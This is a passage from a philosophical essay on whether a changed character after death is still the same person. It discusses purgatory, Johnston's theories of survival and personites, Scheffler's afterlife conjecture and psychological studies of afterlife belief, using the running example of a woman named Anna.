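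*Purgatory, Hypertime, & Temporal Experience* (Rutledge, 2018) offers defenders of purgatory two ways to fit a long purgatory into a short time. First, God could move people into a second dimension of time. Rutledge imagines Bethany, who desperately wants coffee but has five minutes to get to a meeting. God takes her to another timeline, where she spends fifteen minutes making and drinking it, and then returns her to the moment she left. God could give someone a century of purgatory in the same way. Alternatively, purgatory could merely *feel* long, as some dreams do. Davis develops this second suggestion and argues that the time a person experiences is what matters.

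Either option would make purgatory compatible with the deadline. But a defender who accepts the second option concedes that purgatory requires no particular amount of real time, so it could last one second if Jones could live through enough in it.

### Three conditions on a change of values

The debate about purgatory conflates three conditions that might make a changed character still belong to the same person. The change might have to be gradual. The later character might have to develop from the earlier one rather than be designed from scratch. Or the person might have to play a part in the change herself. A change that meets one of these conditions usually meets the others, but not always.

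In the first of three imagined cases, captors spend ten years persuading Anna that honesty is for fools, until she agrees and is grateful to them. In the second, a landlord visits one of his own flats, sees a child sleeping beside a wet wall, and can never again treat his tenants as he did that morning. The third adapts an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which Eleonore Stump discusses in Byerly's *Death, Immortality and Eternal Life* (2021). A drug addict hates his addiction and always loses his struggle against it, until he takes a pill that removes the craving overnight.

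| Case | Is it gradual? | Does the new character grow out of the old one? | Does the person play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow brainwashing | Yes | Yes, since the captors work on the beliefs and fears she already has | No, they only work on her |
| Sudden conversion | No | Yes, if the landlord already cared about children | Yes, he responds to what he sees |
| Freely chosen cure | No | Yes, since the rest of his character stays as it was | Yes, he wanted it and took the pill |

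Most people would say that the landlord and the addict are still themselves, perhaps more so than before, and that the captors have robbed Anna of something. So a sudden change can be a person's own, and a gradual one may not be. Slowness is still a useful safeguard, because it usually gives a person time to understand what is happening to her and to object.

Growing out of the old character isn't enough either, since Anna's character after brainwashing also grows out of her old one. But that connection still matters, because if God gave Anna's soul a ready-made, flawless character, nothing she had cared about would influence what the survivor cared about.

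Brainwashing seems to differ from the other two cases in the part the person herself plays in the change, but it is hard to say what that part must be. Her approval of the result can't be enough, because the brainwashed Anna approves wholeheartedly. Stump makes a related objection to the idea, drawn from Frankfurt's work, that a person's true self consists of the desires she wants to have. She describes a gifted teenager who gives up sport and fails at school to collect Elvis Presley memorabilia, and is perfectly content to be like that. His parents would think he had lost himself, and Stump thinks they would be right.

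Requiring consent in advance would exclude the brainwashing, but it would also exclude the landlord's change, since he did not know it was coming and might have stayed at home if he had. He noticed a reason and let it move him. The captors may also have given Anna reasons, but if they had to exhaust and frighten her before she would accept them, the reasons were not what changed her mind.

Barnard's case for purgatory gives believers another reason to insist that people take part in their own improvement. If God is willing to perfect people instantly after death, it is hard to see why he doesn't do it now and spare the world much cruelty. He may think it better for people to help improve themselves, but that would be just as good a reason to let them do so after they die.

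### A character that cannot choose wrong

Whoever completes the change, the result is a person who can't do wrong. Pawl and Timpe think she can still be free, though it may seem otherwise. They assume that a person doesn't act freely if causes outside her control determine everything she does, so they can't say that God simply makes people good. They propose instead that a person in heaven is free because her own free choices formed the character that now rules out doing wrong.

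They point out that people are already like this in small ways. Neither of them could bring himself to torture a child for a nickel, and neither feels less free for it. On their account, character affects both what a person sees as a reason and how much weight she gives it. A kind person doesn't see the nickel as any reason to torture the child, and she gives the child's welfare more weight than a greedy person would. In heaven, a perfect character would make every wrong act unthinkable in this way, but it would still leave open many choices between good things, such as whether to sing or play the harp, or whom to pray for.

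On this view, God could give Anna a perfect character tomorrow, but she would then not be free. Since hardly anyone has a perfect character at death, Pawl and Timpe suggest that people could finish forming theirs in purgatory.

Hartman (2021), in *Heavenly Freedom and Two Models of Character Perfection*, considers Jenny, who has lived badly, repents on her deathbed and dies soon afterwards. If God perfects her immediately, the character that keeps her from doing wrong is almost entirely his work, and it is hard to see how she could be free. Hartman argues that she could still have some freedom, because being given a good character and developing one differ only in degree. Even virtues that people build over decades are partly gifts from the parents and communities who taught them what is good and trained their desires. But Jenny would have more freedom if she helped form her own character,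 so God has a reason to give her the chance.

In *The realm of enhanced agency*, Hoque (2025) tries to answer an objection from Simon Kittle. Many believers say that God permits evil because the freedom to choose between good and evil is so valuable. Yet they also say that heaven is supremely good, even though nobody there has this freedom. The choices left in heaven, such as between a harp and a choir, hardly seem valuable enough to justify the suffering on earth. Pawl and Timpe can reply that people need the freedom to do wrong only for a time, so that they can make a good character their own. Hoque adds that heaven might offer a far greater range of goods than harps and choirs, so that choosing between them would matter a great deal.

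Anna doesn't have to explain why God permits evil, so Kittle's objection is less pressing for her. She has more reason to worry that a freely formed character can be a bad one. Pawl and Timpe themselves imagine that Satan freely became so vicious that he can no longer do anything good. If Anna nursed her grudge until forgiveness was unthinkable, that character would also be her own work, and she might be unable to see any reason to change it. Their account helps to explain when a character belongs to a person, but Anna also needs to know whether that character is worth having.

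### Saul on the road to Damascus

Johnston (2024), in *Surviving Death, Again*, suggests a test for both how suddenly and how far a character may change. He thinks what a person can rationally want from survival is a "package deal". She wants to exist in the future (Johnston has his own theory of what that takes), and she wants her life then to be "an intelligible and worthy development" of her present life. Parfit's psychological continuity is only a rough guide to whether she would get the second part, since a worthy change might break that continuity.

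Johnston's example of a worthy change is Saul of Tarsus. Saul was persecuting the first Christians when an overwhelming experience on the road to Damascus made him stop. He joined them and, as the apostle Paul, became their greatest missionary and wrote the letter that Turner relies on. His new life frustrated the aims he had set out with that morning, so it would have failed Williams's test that a future life must offer hope for one's present aims. But we can easily see it as a development of his old life, because he worked tirelessly both before and after Damascus for what he thought God wanted, though his idea of what that was had changed.

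It is hard to say who decides what is worthy. Before his conversion, Saul would have called his future a betrayal if someone had described it to him. His later approval is no better a test, because the brainwashed Anna approves too. Anna therefore has to use her present judgment about what is good, while allowing that it could be wrong, as Saul's was.

People can also disagree about which of their traits are defects. Stump describes a video in which Timpe asks whether there is disability in heaven. Some people without disabilities kindly explained that nobody there would have one, and some disabled people were indignant at the idea. Stump also mentions Gloria Lenhoff, a concert singer with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs some mental abilities but often brings great sociability and sometimes a gift for music. If removing her impairments also removed her warmth and her voice,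 it would be hard to see the result as a worthy development of her life. But Helen Keller hoped to see and hear in the next world, so losing her impairments would have fulfilled an old wish.

Anna can apply the test to several women who might wake after her death, assuming that each of them is numerically Anna:

| What she is like | Is it an intelligible development? | Is it a worthy one? |
|---|---|---|
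| She has lost her grudge and is otherwise the same | Yes, since Anna had thought of mending the quarrel | Yes |
| She looks after frightened newcomers and no longer binds books | Yes, if she brings the same patience to it | Yes, though Anna may be sorry about the books |
| She sings hymns all day and never asks about her children | No, unless something explains why she stopped caring | Not by any standard Anna can now recognise |
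| She has learned, over centuries, to enjoy deceiving people | Yes, one step at a time | No |

The grudge could disappear overnight without harming Anna. She already half disapproves of it, so she would be like the addict who wakes up without his craving. If the change puzzled her, a short explanation would be enough.

It would be different if heaven required her to love every stranger as much as her own children. Perhaps a perfect person would, but Anna doesn't consider her special love for her children a fault. If it vanished overnight, Brown would be right that no announcement could make the change her own. She would first have to see for herself what was wrong with it, if anything is, and that might take a century or, as it did for Saul, an afternoon.

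## Whether a person can survive death by choosing what to care about

Johnston's test for a worthy development assumes that Anna herself will wake after her death, and concerns what her life should then be like. His earlier book, *Surviving Death*, gave values a larger role. In it, Johnston (2010) argued that what people care about determines which future people they are, and that a sufficiently good person literally goes on living after her body dies. This would require no soul, resurrection or other world. If he was right, Anna could have survived death even if she had never received evidence of an afterlife, provided that she cared about the right things.

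Johnston wanted to answer an old complaint about death. Death ends a person's consciousness and her life with others, and it also seems to make being good less important, because the good and the bad come to the same end. He quotes Ecclesiastes, in which the speaker asks why he took the trouble to become wise when "the wise die just like the fools". Religions usually reply that the good are rewarded after death. Johnston looked for a reply that an atheist could accept.

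### How concern could settle identity

As reviewers describe it, his argument has four steps:

1. There is no lasting self that would justify a person's special concern for her own future.
2. Communities could therefore disagree about which future people they will be without any of them making a mistake.
3. The best explanation is that a person's identity over time depends on whose future interests she is deeply disposed to treat as her own.
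4. A perfectly good person is disposed to treat everyone's interests in this way.

Therefore, when her body dies, she lives on in the people who remain and those who come later.

Luper, in *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, explains the first step by comparing the self to a gangster in a film. The projector shows a series of still pictures, and the audience sees one moving man. When Anna wakes up, a field of experience begins, with her bedroom in it and her own body at the centre, and it lasts until she falls asleep. Another begins the next morning, and she takes the two to be a single lasting thing, which she calls herself. Johnston denies that any such thing exists. In his view there is only a person, one human being among many, and nothing about her justifies the special treatment she gives herself.

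Baker (2015), in *Selfless Persons*, agrees that there are no selves of this kind, but thinks that persons have a first-person point of view that no impersonal description of the world can capture. She points out that nobody can count other people's interests as much as her own unless she can think of herself as herself, so even Johnston's ideal person needs a first-person point of view. But she needs it only when she compares the interests, so Baker's point doesn't show that a self lasts from one day to the next.

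For the second step, an article in Boston Review describes two imaginary communities that disagree about a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars. The Transporters are sure they survive the trip and have built a civilisation on Mars. The Luddites are sure the machine kills people, so they stay on Earth and take the bus. If a Transporter learns that whoever steps out on Mars will win a million dollars, he gets in eagerly. A Luddite reacts as if she had been offered a deal in which she jumps to her death and a stranger then gets a million dollars.

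The two communities agree about everything the machine does, so no further evidence about it could show that either is wrong. Johnston concludes that both are right about themselves. Transporters survive the machine because they care about the person on Mars as themselves. Luddites lack that concern, so they don't survive it. He compares identity to colour. A surface is red partly because of how people respond to it, and a future person is Anna partly because of how Anna responds to that person's interests. If Transporters kidnapped a Luddite child and brought her up as one of their own, she would become able to survive the machine. Johnston calls people "protean", after the Greek god Proteus, who could change his shape.

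The Hibernators, another of Johnston's imaginary communities, make this conclusion harder to accept. They sleep for three months and believe that new people get up in the spring. Kazez, who blogged about the book, finds the belief irrational because body and mind both carry on through the winter, and objects that "thinking this way doesn't make it so!" A Hibernator might leave a hole in the roof because she thinks somebody else will get wet. In the spring a woman wakes up under the hole, remembers deciding not to mend it, and has the same sore knee as the woman who decided. It is very natural to say she was foolish about her own future. The machine is a better example for Johnston because it separates body and mind, which normally go together, and leaves people unsure which to follow. But it doesn't show that concern could settle identity when both continue without interruption.

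The last step requires people to be the kind of thing that can be in many places at once. Johnston compares a person to a species such as the tiger, which exists in whatever individual tigers are alive at the time. On his view, most people exist in only one body because they identify with only one future human being. By "identify" he means being disposed to use someone's future interests as starting points when reasoning about what to do. Someone who did this for everybody would exist in everybody, and would gain a new body whenever a baby was born.

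### What Anna would have to become

If this theory is correct, Anna can't survive by wanting to, or by being kind to her family. She has to give the interests of every present and future person as much weight as her own. Luper notes that in theory a wicked person could also live on, for example through her own clones, but Anna has no clones, so complete impartiality is her only way to survive that doesn't depend on an afterlife.

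This would change her values a great deal. Johnston allows special attachments to friends and family, but only to the extent that an impartial observer would agree people owe them. Anna could go on putting her children to bed, since somebody has to and she lives with them. She could not pay for her son's piano lessons if the money would do a stranger's child more good. Kazez doubts that Johnston has considered what it would mean for a person to count herself as one in several billion. She thinks the sacrifices would be enormous and the survival "thin (at best)".

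Anna would survive only in a thin sense, because none of her character would have to survive. People in the next century might not remember her, care about bookbinding or have any qualms about lying. Some would be torturers, and she would be both the torturers and their victims. If Matheson is right that people care more about practical identity than about merely continuing to exist, this is hardly what Anna hoped for.

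Johnston argues that people who are good but not perfectly impartial won't survive death, but they can "see through" it, because many of the things they care about will carry on without them. A selfish man loses everything he thinks important when he dies, whereas Anna would lose much less, since she also wants her children and other people to flourish.

Luper thinks this consolation is weaker than it looks. A good person's interests still count for as much as anyone else's, so she can see impartially that it would be bad for her to die tomorrow. She also can't take much comfort in the people who will outlive her, because nearly all of them will die too. If she cares about them as much as about herself, she should mind their deaths as much as her own. She could avoid this by caring only that *some* people flourish, whoever they are, but then no particular person's death would matter to her.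 Luper finds that attitude repugnant and says Johnston doesn't hold it.

Luper also objects that the theory does little to restore justice. Someone who loves her friends, serves her community and helps strangers in distress still falls short of complete impartiality, and evolution has made it very hard for anyone to do better. So almost all good people would end exactly as the wicked do. Johnston replied that he had never meant to show that people get what they deserve. He wanted to show that "the good are not patsies", that death gives them no reason to be discouraged, and that they are much better off in the face of death than self-involved people.

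This reply makes Johnston's case depend mostly on the consolation, since so few people could hope to survive in the way he describes. Luper has shown that the consolation is limited, but it may still be enough for what Johnston says he wanted. Anna will grieve over her children's deaths, while a man who loves nobody has no such grief to expect. But if she dies knowing that her children are well and have forty good years ahead, she has a reason to be glad, which he lacks. Kazez, who rejects Johnston's claim about survival, thinks that this thought might comfort the dying. Anna could have had that comfort before the news, with the values she already had.

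### Caring about others in order to survive

Suppose that Anna still wants to survive in this way and tries to become impartial in order to do so. Johnston has explained that identifying with people means caring about their good non-derivatively, not merely for the sake of something else. If Anna helps strangers only so that she will live on in them, she doesn't identify with them and so won't live on in them. Belshaw (2010), in a review also called *Surviving Death*, notes that Johnston wants people to change in order to be good, and treats survival as "a welcome side effect".

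Anna might avoid this problem by starting for a selfish reason and coming to care about strangers for their own sake, as she might come to love geometry. But the more she succeeded, the less her own survival would matter to her. Suppose she has become perfectly impartial, and doctors can save two strangers with a transplant that will leave the donor as self-centred as most people are. By volunteering, she would give up her future in the rest of humanity. Yet the same babies would be born and fare just as well whether or not they were also Anna. From an impartial point of view she would lose almost nothing, so she should volunteer, and refusing in order to survive would show that she was not impartial.

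The theory also gives her little reason to start becoming impartial. She doesn't identify with the people of the next century now, so by her present concerns they are other people. If she would lose 5 units a year for 40 years by becoming impartial, she would be giving up 200 units for a future she doesn't yet regard as hers. Someone who wanted to exist in whatever form might still accept that loss. But Kazez asks why everyone should think it important to survive if surviving can amount to so many different things.

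Johnston could answer with the example of the kidnapped child, who feared the machine as a girl and uses it as a woman. She is the same person throughout, so if the woman survives the trip, the girl has a future on Mars. Likewise, if Anna became impartial, she would turn out to have had a future in later humanity all along. But by her present concerns she has no such future, and it is unclear why her later concerns should count instead.

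### When a person changes her mind about who she is

The same difficulty arises for other "self-making" views, on which a person's identity depends partly on her own attitudes. According to Johnston, Zimmerman developed one that would suit a traditional afterlife. On this view, God could create a woman after Anna's death who looks back on Anna's life with the kind of concern people have for their own pasts, and this concern would help to make her Anna.

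Johnston objects that this lets later attitudes determine how many people there were earlier. Suppose Anna dies convinced that death is the end, and the woman God creates is equally convinced that she used to be Anna. If both are right, two people were sitting at Anna's workbench, one who ceased to exist at death and one who survived. If the woman had felt no such connection to Anna, there would have been only one. Johnston thinks the number of people in a room now should depend only on what has happened up to now. He raised the same objection to Lewis's suggestion that two people can share the earlier part of their lives.

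Kovacs, in *Diachronic Self-making*, had already answered a similar worry by giving attitudes a more limited role. He assumes that things extend through time as a road extends through space, and that where we normally count one person, there are many overlapping things of different lengths. Beliefs settle which of these things the word "I" refers to, but don't create any of them. A speaker's intentions similarly help settle what "now" covers. People can truthfully say "it's raining now" during a two-second gap in a day of showers, because they use "now" to mean the whole day.

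In Anna's case, Kovacs would say that two things are at the workbench, one that ends at her death and one that continues in the next world, whatever anyone believes. The dying Anna is right when she thinks "I won't survive this", because she is referring to the shorter-lived thing, and the woman in the next world is also right when she thinks "I made it", because she is referring to the longer-lived one. The woman's only mistake is to think her old belief about death was false, since that belief was about the shorter-lived thing.

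This answers part of Johnston's objection, because the number of things at the workbench doesn't depend on what the woman believes. But the number still depends on whether God creates her, which is also a fact about the future.

Kovacs also limits what people can make true about themselves. A belief that rests on false memories or paranoia doesn't count, even if some overlapping thing fits it. A criminal who has convinced himself that he is innocent, but still hides from the police, is best understood as someone who committed the crime and is deceiving himself. He might count as a different person only if he disowned his past so completely that he went to the police as a witness to the crime. Kovacs also excludes anything with too large a physical or mental break, so later humanity as a whole would probably not qualify as Anna.

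Within these limits, Anna could survive by changing what she believes about herself. But if "I" came to refer to something that lasts longer, the same events would still happen. A village can double its population by redrawing its boundary, without anyone moving in. If Anna is afraid that no one in the next world will feel what happens there as she feels things now, changing what "I" refers to gives her no reason to be less afraid.

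### Personites

Kovacs accepts that several people may be sitting in Anna's chair and thinking her thoughts. Johnston came to believe that this would make it impossible to live ethically, and that the same problem affects every theory on which a person's continued existence is just physical or mental continuity. He calls the shorter-lived things that share a person's body "personites".

Johnston's example is a boy called Corsicus, who spends much of his childhood practising scales and grows up to enjoy a life of music. If Corsicus is a series of stages, the stages from his first seven years make up a shorter-lived thing, a personite, that had all the tedium and never enjoyed the music. Another boy, Sardinius, has an exactly similar life until he dies the night before his eighth birthday. Sardinius obviously matters morally. Johnston relies on the principle that if two lasting things are exactly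 alike at every moment of the period in which one matters morally, the other matters morally in that period too. The seven-year personite is exactly like Sardinius throughout, so it matters as well, and Corsicus's teachers made it suffer for somebody else's benefit.

Anna's plan B would do the same thing. The personite that ends with her earthly body gives up 120 units to prepare for the next world and gets nothing back, while a longer-lived thing collects the 1,200. Ordinary life is full of such cases, as the ORB's *Metaphysical Dangers, and the Danger of Metaphysics*, a profile of Johnston by Daniel Kodsi, makes clear:

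| What a person does | Which of the things that share her body lose by it |
|---|---|
| Changes in any way she could avoid | Those that cannot survive the change |
| Studies or saves for later | Those that end before the benefit arrives |
| Makes sacrifices for others | Those that pay the cost without having agreed to it |
| Makes a promise | Those that begin afterwards and have to keep it |

Divine judgment would also become unfair. If a man is kind until he is fifty and then turns cruel, a personite that ended at fifty never did anything wrong. Johnston asks why God should deny it a reward because of what happened after it ended.

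The obvious reply is that only whole persons count, not personites. Johnston compares this to announcing, as a surprising discovery, that only white men matter. The comparison is harsh, since nobody can give a personite anything without also giving it to the person. But if the personite is exactly like Sardinius and Sardinius matters, anyone who makes this reply has to explain why the personite doesn't. Another reply is that personites don't exist. Johnston answers that it would then be a remarkable coincidence that evolution had led people to notice exactly the things that are there. Kowalczyk (2022) rejects Johnston's argument in *Johnston versus Johnston*. He disputes Johnston's understanding of which features belong to a thing in itself, and argues that a plausible ethics is possible even if personites matter as much as persons. Kovacs takes the problem seriously but leaves it for another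 occasion.

Johnston says that problems of this kind led him to change his view of survival. He leaves readers to find such a problem in his 2010 theory. One candidate is that if Anna's pattern of concern picks out one series of future bodies as hers, a slightly narrower pattern would pick out a shorter series, such as everyone born in the next fifty years. The thing that exists in the shorter series would be just like Anna today, and would lose from any sacrifice she made for people born later.

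### Embodied wills

In "Surviving Death, Again", Johnston proposes that each of us is an embodied will. A "will", in his sense, is a subject that experiences some things as good or bad and can act to secure what it values. It needs a body to supply its experiences and carry out its decisions. Anna will exist at some future time if a will embodied at that time is numerically the same as hers. This sameness is a further fact, which doesn't consist in any physical or mental continuity.

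So there are no personites of the kind that raised the problem. The will that practised the scales is the same will that later enjoys the music, so nobody has exploited anybody. "Corsicus before his eighth birthday" is only a way of talking about Corsicus, just as "Philip on Mondays" doesn't name a second man besides Philip.

Johnston's case for the possibility of life after death comes from his account of what is essential to a person:

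1. Everything essential to a thing follows from a single basic fact about what it is.
2. The basic fact about Anna is that she is this particular embodied will.
3. It follows that she must have some body that supplies her experiences and carries out her decisions.
4. It doesn't follow that she must have the body she has now.

Therefore, it is possible for Anna to exist in another body.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Someone who thinks Anna is basically a living animal will reject it and conclude that she can't outlive the animal. Against this, Johnston argues that a mind is more than the workings of a brain. Once someone has put a slice of ham between two slices of bread, not even God could prevent there being a ham sandwich. But it seems God could have made a brain and left it without a mind, so a mind can't be related to a brain as a sandwich is to its ingredients.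 This won't persuade anyone who thinks a working brain guarantees a mind as surely as ham and bread guarantee a sandwich. Even if a mind is something more, showing that the same mind could move to another body takes a further argument.

His other argument is practical. In the ORB profile he concedes that nobody can discover by science or pure reason what people essentially are, but he thinks that if they were only physical or mental processes, they would have to give up most of ethical life. Following William James, he holds that when the evidence doesn't settle an urgent practical question, a person may take a stand for practical reasons. Kodsi isn't convinced and suggests the argument might equally show that there are no facts about what we ought to do. Even if James is right and Anna may think of herself as a will, that wouldn't make it more likely that she is one.

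Johnston doesn't claim to have shown that anyone gets a second body. His new view is also less consoling than the old one in some ways. He writes that even if people live again, each death will be "a catastrophic loss" of attachments to children, friends and everyone else a person has known.

It also means that Anna's values no longer affect whether she survives, as they did in his earlier theory. A will has to be able to value things, but it doesn't have to value anything in particular, so she could become a saint or a cheat in the next world and still be Anna. Caring about more people wouldn't make her will more likely to continue. Locke's objections to souls apply to wills too, since a baby with none of Anna's memories could be her while a woman with all of them was somebody else.

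## What people value when they believe that something continues after death

Under Johnston's earlier theory, Anna had to care about everyone in the future to live on in them. Samuel Scheffler thinks people already depend on future generations to a surprising degree, although few expect to live on in anyone. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he argues for this with two imaginary disasters and then asks what they would mean to someone who expects to survive death.

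### Two ways for the world to end

Suppose you know that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler doubts that you would be indifferent to the collision just because you would never experience it, and he takes this as evidence that people care about more than their own experiences. He thinks you would simply be appalled, and doubts that you would first weigh the end of torture and genocide against the end of love and friendship.

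He then asks which of your activities would still seem worthwhile. A cancer researcher would probably lose heart, because a cure may be decades away and most of the patients it would help will never be born. So would people who work to reform a government or keep up a tradition, and fewer people would want children. Scheffler is less sure that novelists and historians would lose heart. He expects the pursuit of personal comfort to lose the least value, though he wonders what would still feel comfortable.

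Unsurprisingly, people give up on goals they cannot reach. But Scheffler finds it remarkable that the researcher isn't discouraged by the thought of her own death, even if she expects to die before anyone finds the cure. In this respect, other people's survival matters more to her than her own.

Much of your horror at the asteroid would come from the deaths of people you love. To exclude that factor, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have been infertile for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can live out a normal life, but no more children will be born. James's characters sink into apathy. Even sex loses its appeal, and the government opens pornography shops to revive interest in it. Scheffler doesn't rely on every detail of the novel, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many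 activities, see less reason to pursue them and feel less about how they went. On his account of valuing, this means they would largely have stopped valuing those activities.

A critic could say that infertility shocks James's characters because they had expected humanity to go on, whereas we all grow up knowing that we will die. Scheffler replies that people who grew up as the last generation would probably lack confidence from the start. That is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment, and people often predict badly how they would cope with a great loss, as Sullivan's example of disability shows. But Scheffler's main comparison doesn't depend on how deep the despair would be. Everyone alive today will die in the not too distant future, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. It is hard to believe that they would be as calm about universal infertility.

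### People who expect to survive

Many religious people say that life would be pointless without a personal afterlife. Scheffler answers that people who don't believe in one seem to manage quite well. They fall in love, work hard, and are pleased or disappointed by how things turn out. Anna was one of them until she was forty. Her old belief about death had not made her life less valuable, so learning of an afterlife cannot restore value she had lost.

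Scheffler's lectures are mainly about people like the earlier Anna, and he is more tentative about believers. If they expect everyone to live on elsewhere, the end of human life on earth might seem less terrible to them, though they would still lose interest in curing cancer. He considers whether a person needs confidence in either her own survival after death or humanity's survival on earth. If so, he thinks belief in a personal afterlife carries a danger, because it may make people accept the end of life on earth too readily.

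The two kinds of afterlife are poor substitutes for each other in Anna's case. She binds books for readers, so if humanity were about to die out, her own survival in a world without books wouldn't give her work a purpose. But she also loves her children, who could flourish in either world. Learning that she will survive death could therefore make some of her values less dependent on humanity's future without changing how much the others depend on it.

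Scheffler also imagines choosing between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only human being on earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation, mainly because he thinks almost nothing would matter in a world without other people. Likewise, Anna has little reason to look forward to her 600 years in the next world if she would spend them alone.

Scheffler thinks that people want, among other things, to have a place in the future. If friends and relatives will outlive you, the future seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Some survey evidence fits this view. *Self-esteem and immortality* reports that among 7,404 American students in seven samples, those with higher self-esteem believed more strongly that people would remember them and that they would have an impact after death. Students with this belief also tended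 to be less lonely and less depressed, though surveys of this kind can't show whether the belief causes these differences or results from them.

### Cholbi's reply

Scheffler concludes from the two disasters that people care about more than experiences, don't simply want the best overall results, want to preserve what they value, and want a personal connection with the future. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, agrees that we have reason to hope that humanity survives us, but argues that a person with none of these attitudes would have just as much reason.

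Someone who thinks only experiences have value can dread what the last generation will go through, including grief and the collapse of everything it worked for. Someone who cares only about results can want humanity to continue because more good lives would make the world better. Cholbi adds that results become hard to ignore when we decide what to do about extinction. If humanity could continue only through descendants whose lives were barely worth living, any reasonable person would take their misery into account.

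Valuing something also doesn't always mean wanting to preserve it. Childhood is valuable, but it would be a mistake to want to stay a child. To discuss personal connection with the future, Cholbi borrows the philosopher Galen Strawson's idea of an "Episodic", someone who knows that she is a human being with a long past but has little sense that the self she is now was there years ago or will be there years from now. She doesn't think of her life as a story that later generations might complete, but she can still think it better if the human species lasts longer.

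Cholbi's account weakens Scheffler's evidence for his picture of valuing, but it explains the infertility case less well than the asteroid case. It attributes the last generation's suffering partly to the years of life people lose by dying, and in James's novel, which describes the infertility case, nobody dies early, so her characters lose no more years than we do. Cholbi also defends the hope that humanity continues, whereas Scheffler's conjecture is about how losing that hope would affect everything else we value. An Episodic who cares only about results, for example, could be very sorry about extinction and still enjoy her dinner and her library as much as before.

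Anna's response to the news will depend on which of these people she resembles. Happy lives in the next world count towards what she wants if she wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs, but not if she wants her town and its trades to last.

### Telling people that there is an afterlife

Some psychologists have given people evidence about life after death and measured the effects. Most of them work with terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people want to live but know that they will die. They protect themselves from the resulting terror with self-esteem and with a cultural worldview, a shared picture of the world that gives their lives lasting meaning. The worldview may include literal immortality, such as heaven, or symbolic immortality, such as being part of a nation or creating a body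 of work that outlasts them. The theory predicts that people who have just thought about death will cling harder to both protections, but less so if someone has reassured them that death isn't the end.

Dechesne and colleagues tested the second prediction in three studies in 2003. Participants read an essay for or against the existence of an afterlife, and wrote about death or another topic. People normally become more willing to agree with a flattering description of their personality after a reminder of death. In these studies, only participants who had read the essay against an afterlife showed this effect.

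Wisman and Heflick (2015), in *Hopelessly mortal*, used similar essays to study hope. One of their experiments had these steps:

1. Eighty students at the University of Kent completed a questionnaire about their self-esteem.
2. Half wrote about their own death and half wrote about physical pain.
3. They did a word search puzzle, so that thoughts of death would fade from their minds.
4. They read a short text about near-death experiences. One version said that chemical changes in the dying brain could not account for them and that they were much the same in every culture, which supported life after death. The other version said the opposite.
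5. They filled in a questionnaire comparing what they wanted from the future with what they expected.

Among students who read that there was no support for an afterlife, those with low self-esteem were less hopeful if they had written about death than if they had written about pain. The difference was about 0.8 points on an index with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Among students who read the text supporting an afterlife, writing about death made no clear difference to hope, whatever their self-esteem. The evidence that the effect of writing about death depended on both self-esteem and the text only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .041).

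In another experiment, Wisman and Heflick had 200 Americans read either that research on a gene could soon lengthen human life dramatically or that it never would. Among people with low self-esteem, thinking about death lowered hope by about half a point on a five-point scale after the discouraging text and raised it by about as much after the encouraging one. This experiment was larger, but it gives only indirect evidence about belief in an afterlife because it tested the prospect of a longer life on earth.

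It isn't clear that the Kent students came to believe in an afterlife. When Wisman and Heflick asked them how reliable and important the research sounded, the average answer for the favourable text was 2.59 out of 5. No group read about an unrelated subject for comparison. Wisman and Heflick think that the promise of an afterlife protected hope, rather than that its denial damaged hope, because the second group's results resembled those of their earlier experiments, which used no essay. This inference is reasonable but weak, because each group had so few students.

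For people with a secular worldview, evidence of an afterlife might be a threat as well as a comfort. *No Atheists in Foxholes* (2012) reports that such evidence protected atheists from the effects of thinking about death. Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020), in *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects*, reanalysed earlier data, found them ambiguous and ran two larger experiments. In one, they gave 382 atheists a text that supported or rejected an afterlife, reminded some of them of death, and measured how strongly they defended secular views. The reminder made them defend those views more strongly, and the text supporting an afterlife did not prevent this. In the other, 360 atheists read about either an afterlife or medical technology that could extend life indefinitely, and only the medical text removed the effect.

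Anna might therefore find the news less comforting than a churchgoer would. She would learn that she may not die for good, but also that much of what she believed about the world was wrong.

### Caring less about the earth

Scheffler's worry that believers might accept the end of life on earth too readily has some experimental support. PsyPost describes five studies in which people who believed strongly in an immortal soul were more accepting of scenarios in which the world ends. In the last study, the researchers gave 74 participants an article that put the end 50 to 200 years away. They chose the dates so that the disaster would not kill the participants' friends, relatives or likely grandchildren, much as Scheffler used the infertility case to set aside grief for particular people. Strong believers in a soul were still more accepting than weak believers.

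The participants already held their belief before the study, so something else about them might explain the difference. A person who expects the Last Judgment may agree with an article about the end of the world because she thinks such an end is likely, even if she would be as sorry as anyone to see it happen. Someone who minds extinction less because she thinks the victims will live on does not necessarily care less about people.

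Some evidence suggests that people can also substitute a lasting nation for an afterlife. Scott (2019) found in *Awareness and Athanasia* that reminders of death led people to think the United States would last longer, but only if they had little belief in an afterlife. In a later study, described in PsyPost's *New study sheds light on the interplay between belief in an afterlife*, people who denied an afterlife were more likely to feel that their own identity was one with their country's. If people do use their nation this way, Anna may become less patriotic when she no longer needs a substitute for her own survival, which would mean that her patriotism was partly instrumental.

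The idea of literal immortality doesn't always comfort people more than the idea of symbolic immortality. *Literal vs. Symbolic Immortality*, a thesis on religious belief, reports that after a reminder of death, thinking about symbolic immortality reduced people's search for meaning more than thinking about literal immortality did.

Beliefs about who gets into heaven may influence how people treat outsiders. Reece et al. (2023), in *Eternal outgroups*, suggest that some afterlife beliefs partly explain the link between religiosity and prejudice, because they divide people into groups with different fates. They add that nonbelievers can be prejudiced too, since atheists and agnostics in other studies discriminated against Christians. If Anna learned that the next world admits only one religion, she might start to see her neighbours differently, even though the admission rule would have no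 bearing on how much they matter.

### What the measurements mean

None of these researchers asked whether people had begun to care about something new for its own sake. The quantities they did measure could change while a person's terminal values stayed the same:

| What the researchers measured | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a flattering description of oneself | The person wants more or less reassurance |
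| Defence of a worldview | She holds on more or less tightly to values she already has |
| Hope | She expects to get more or less of what she already wants |
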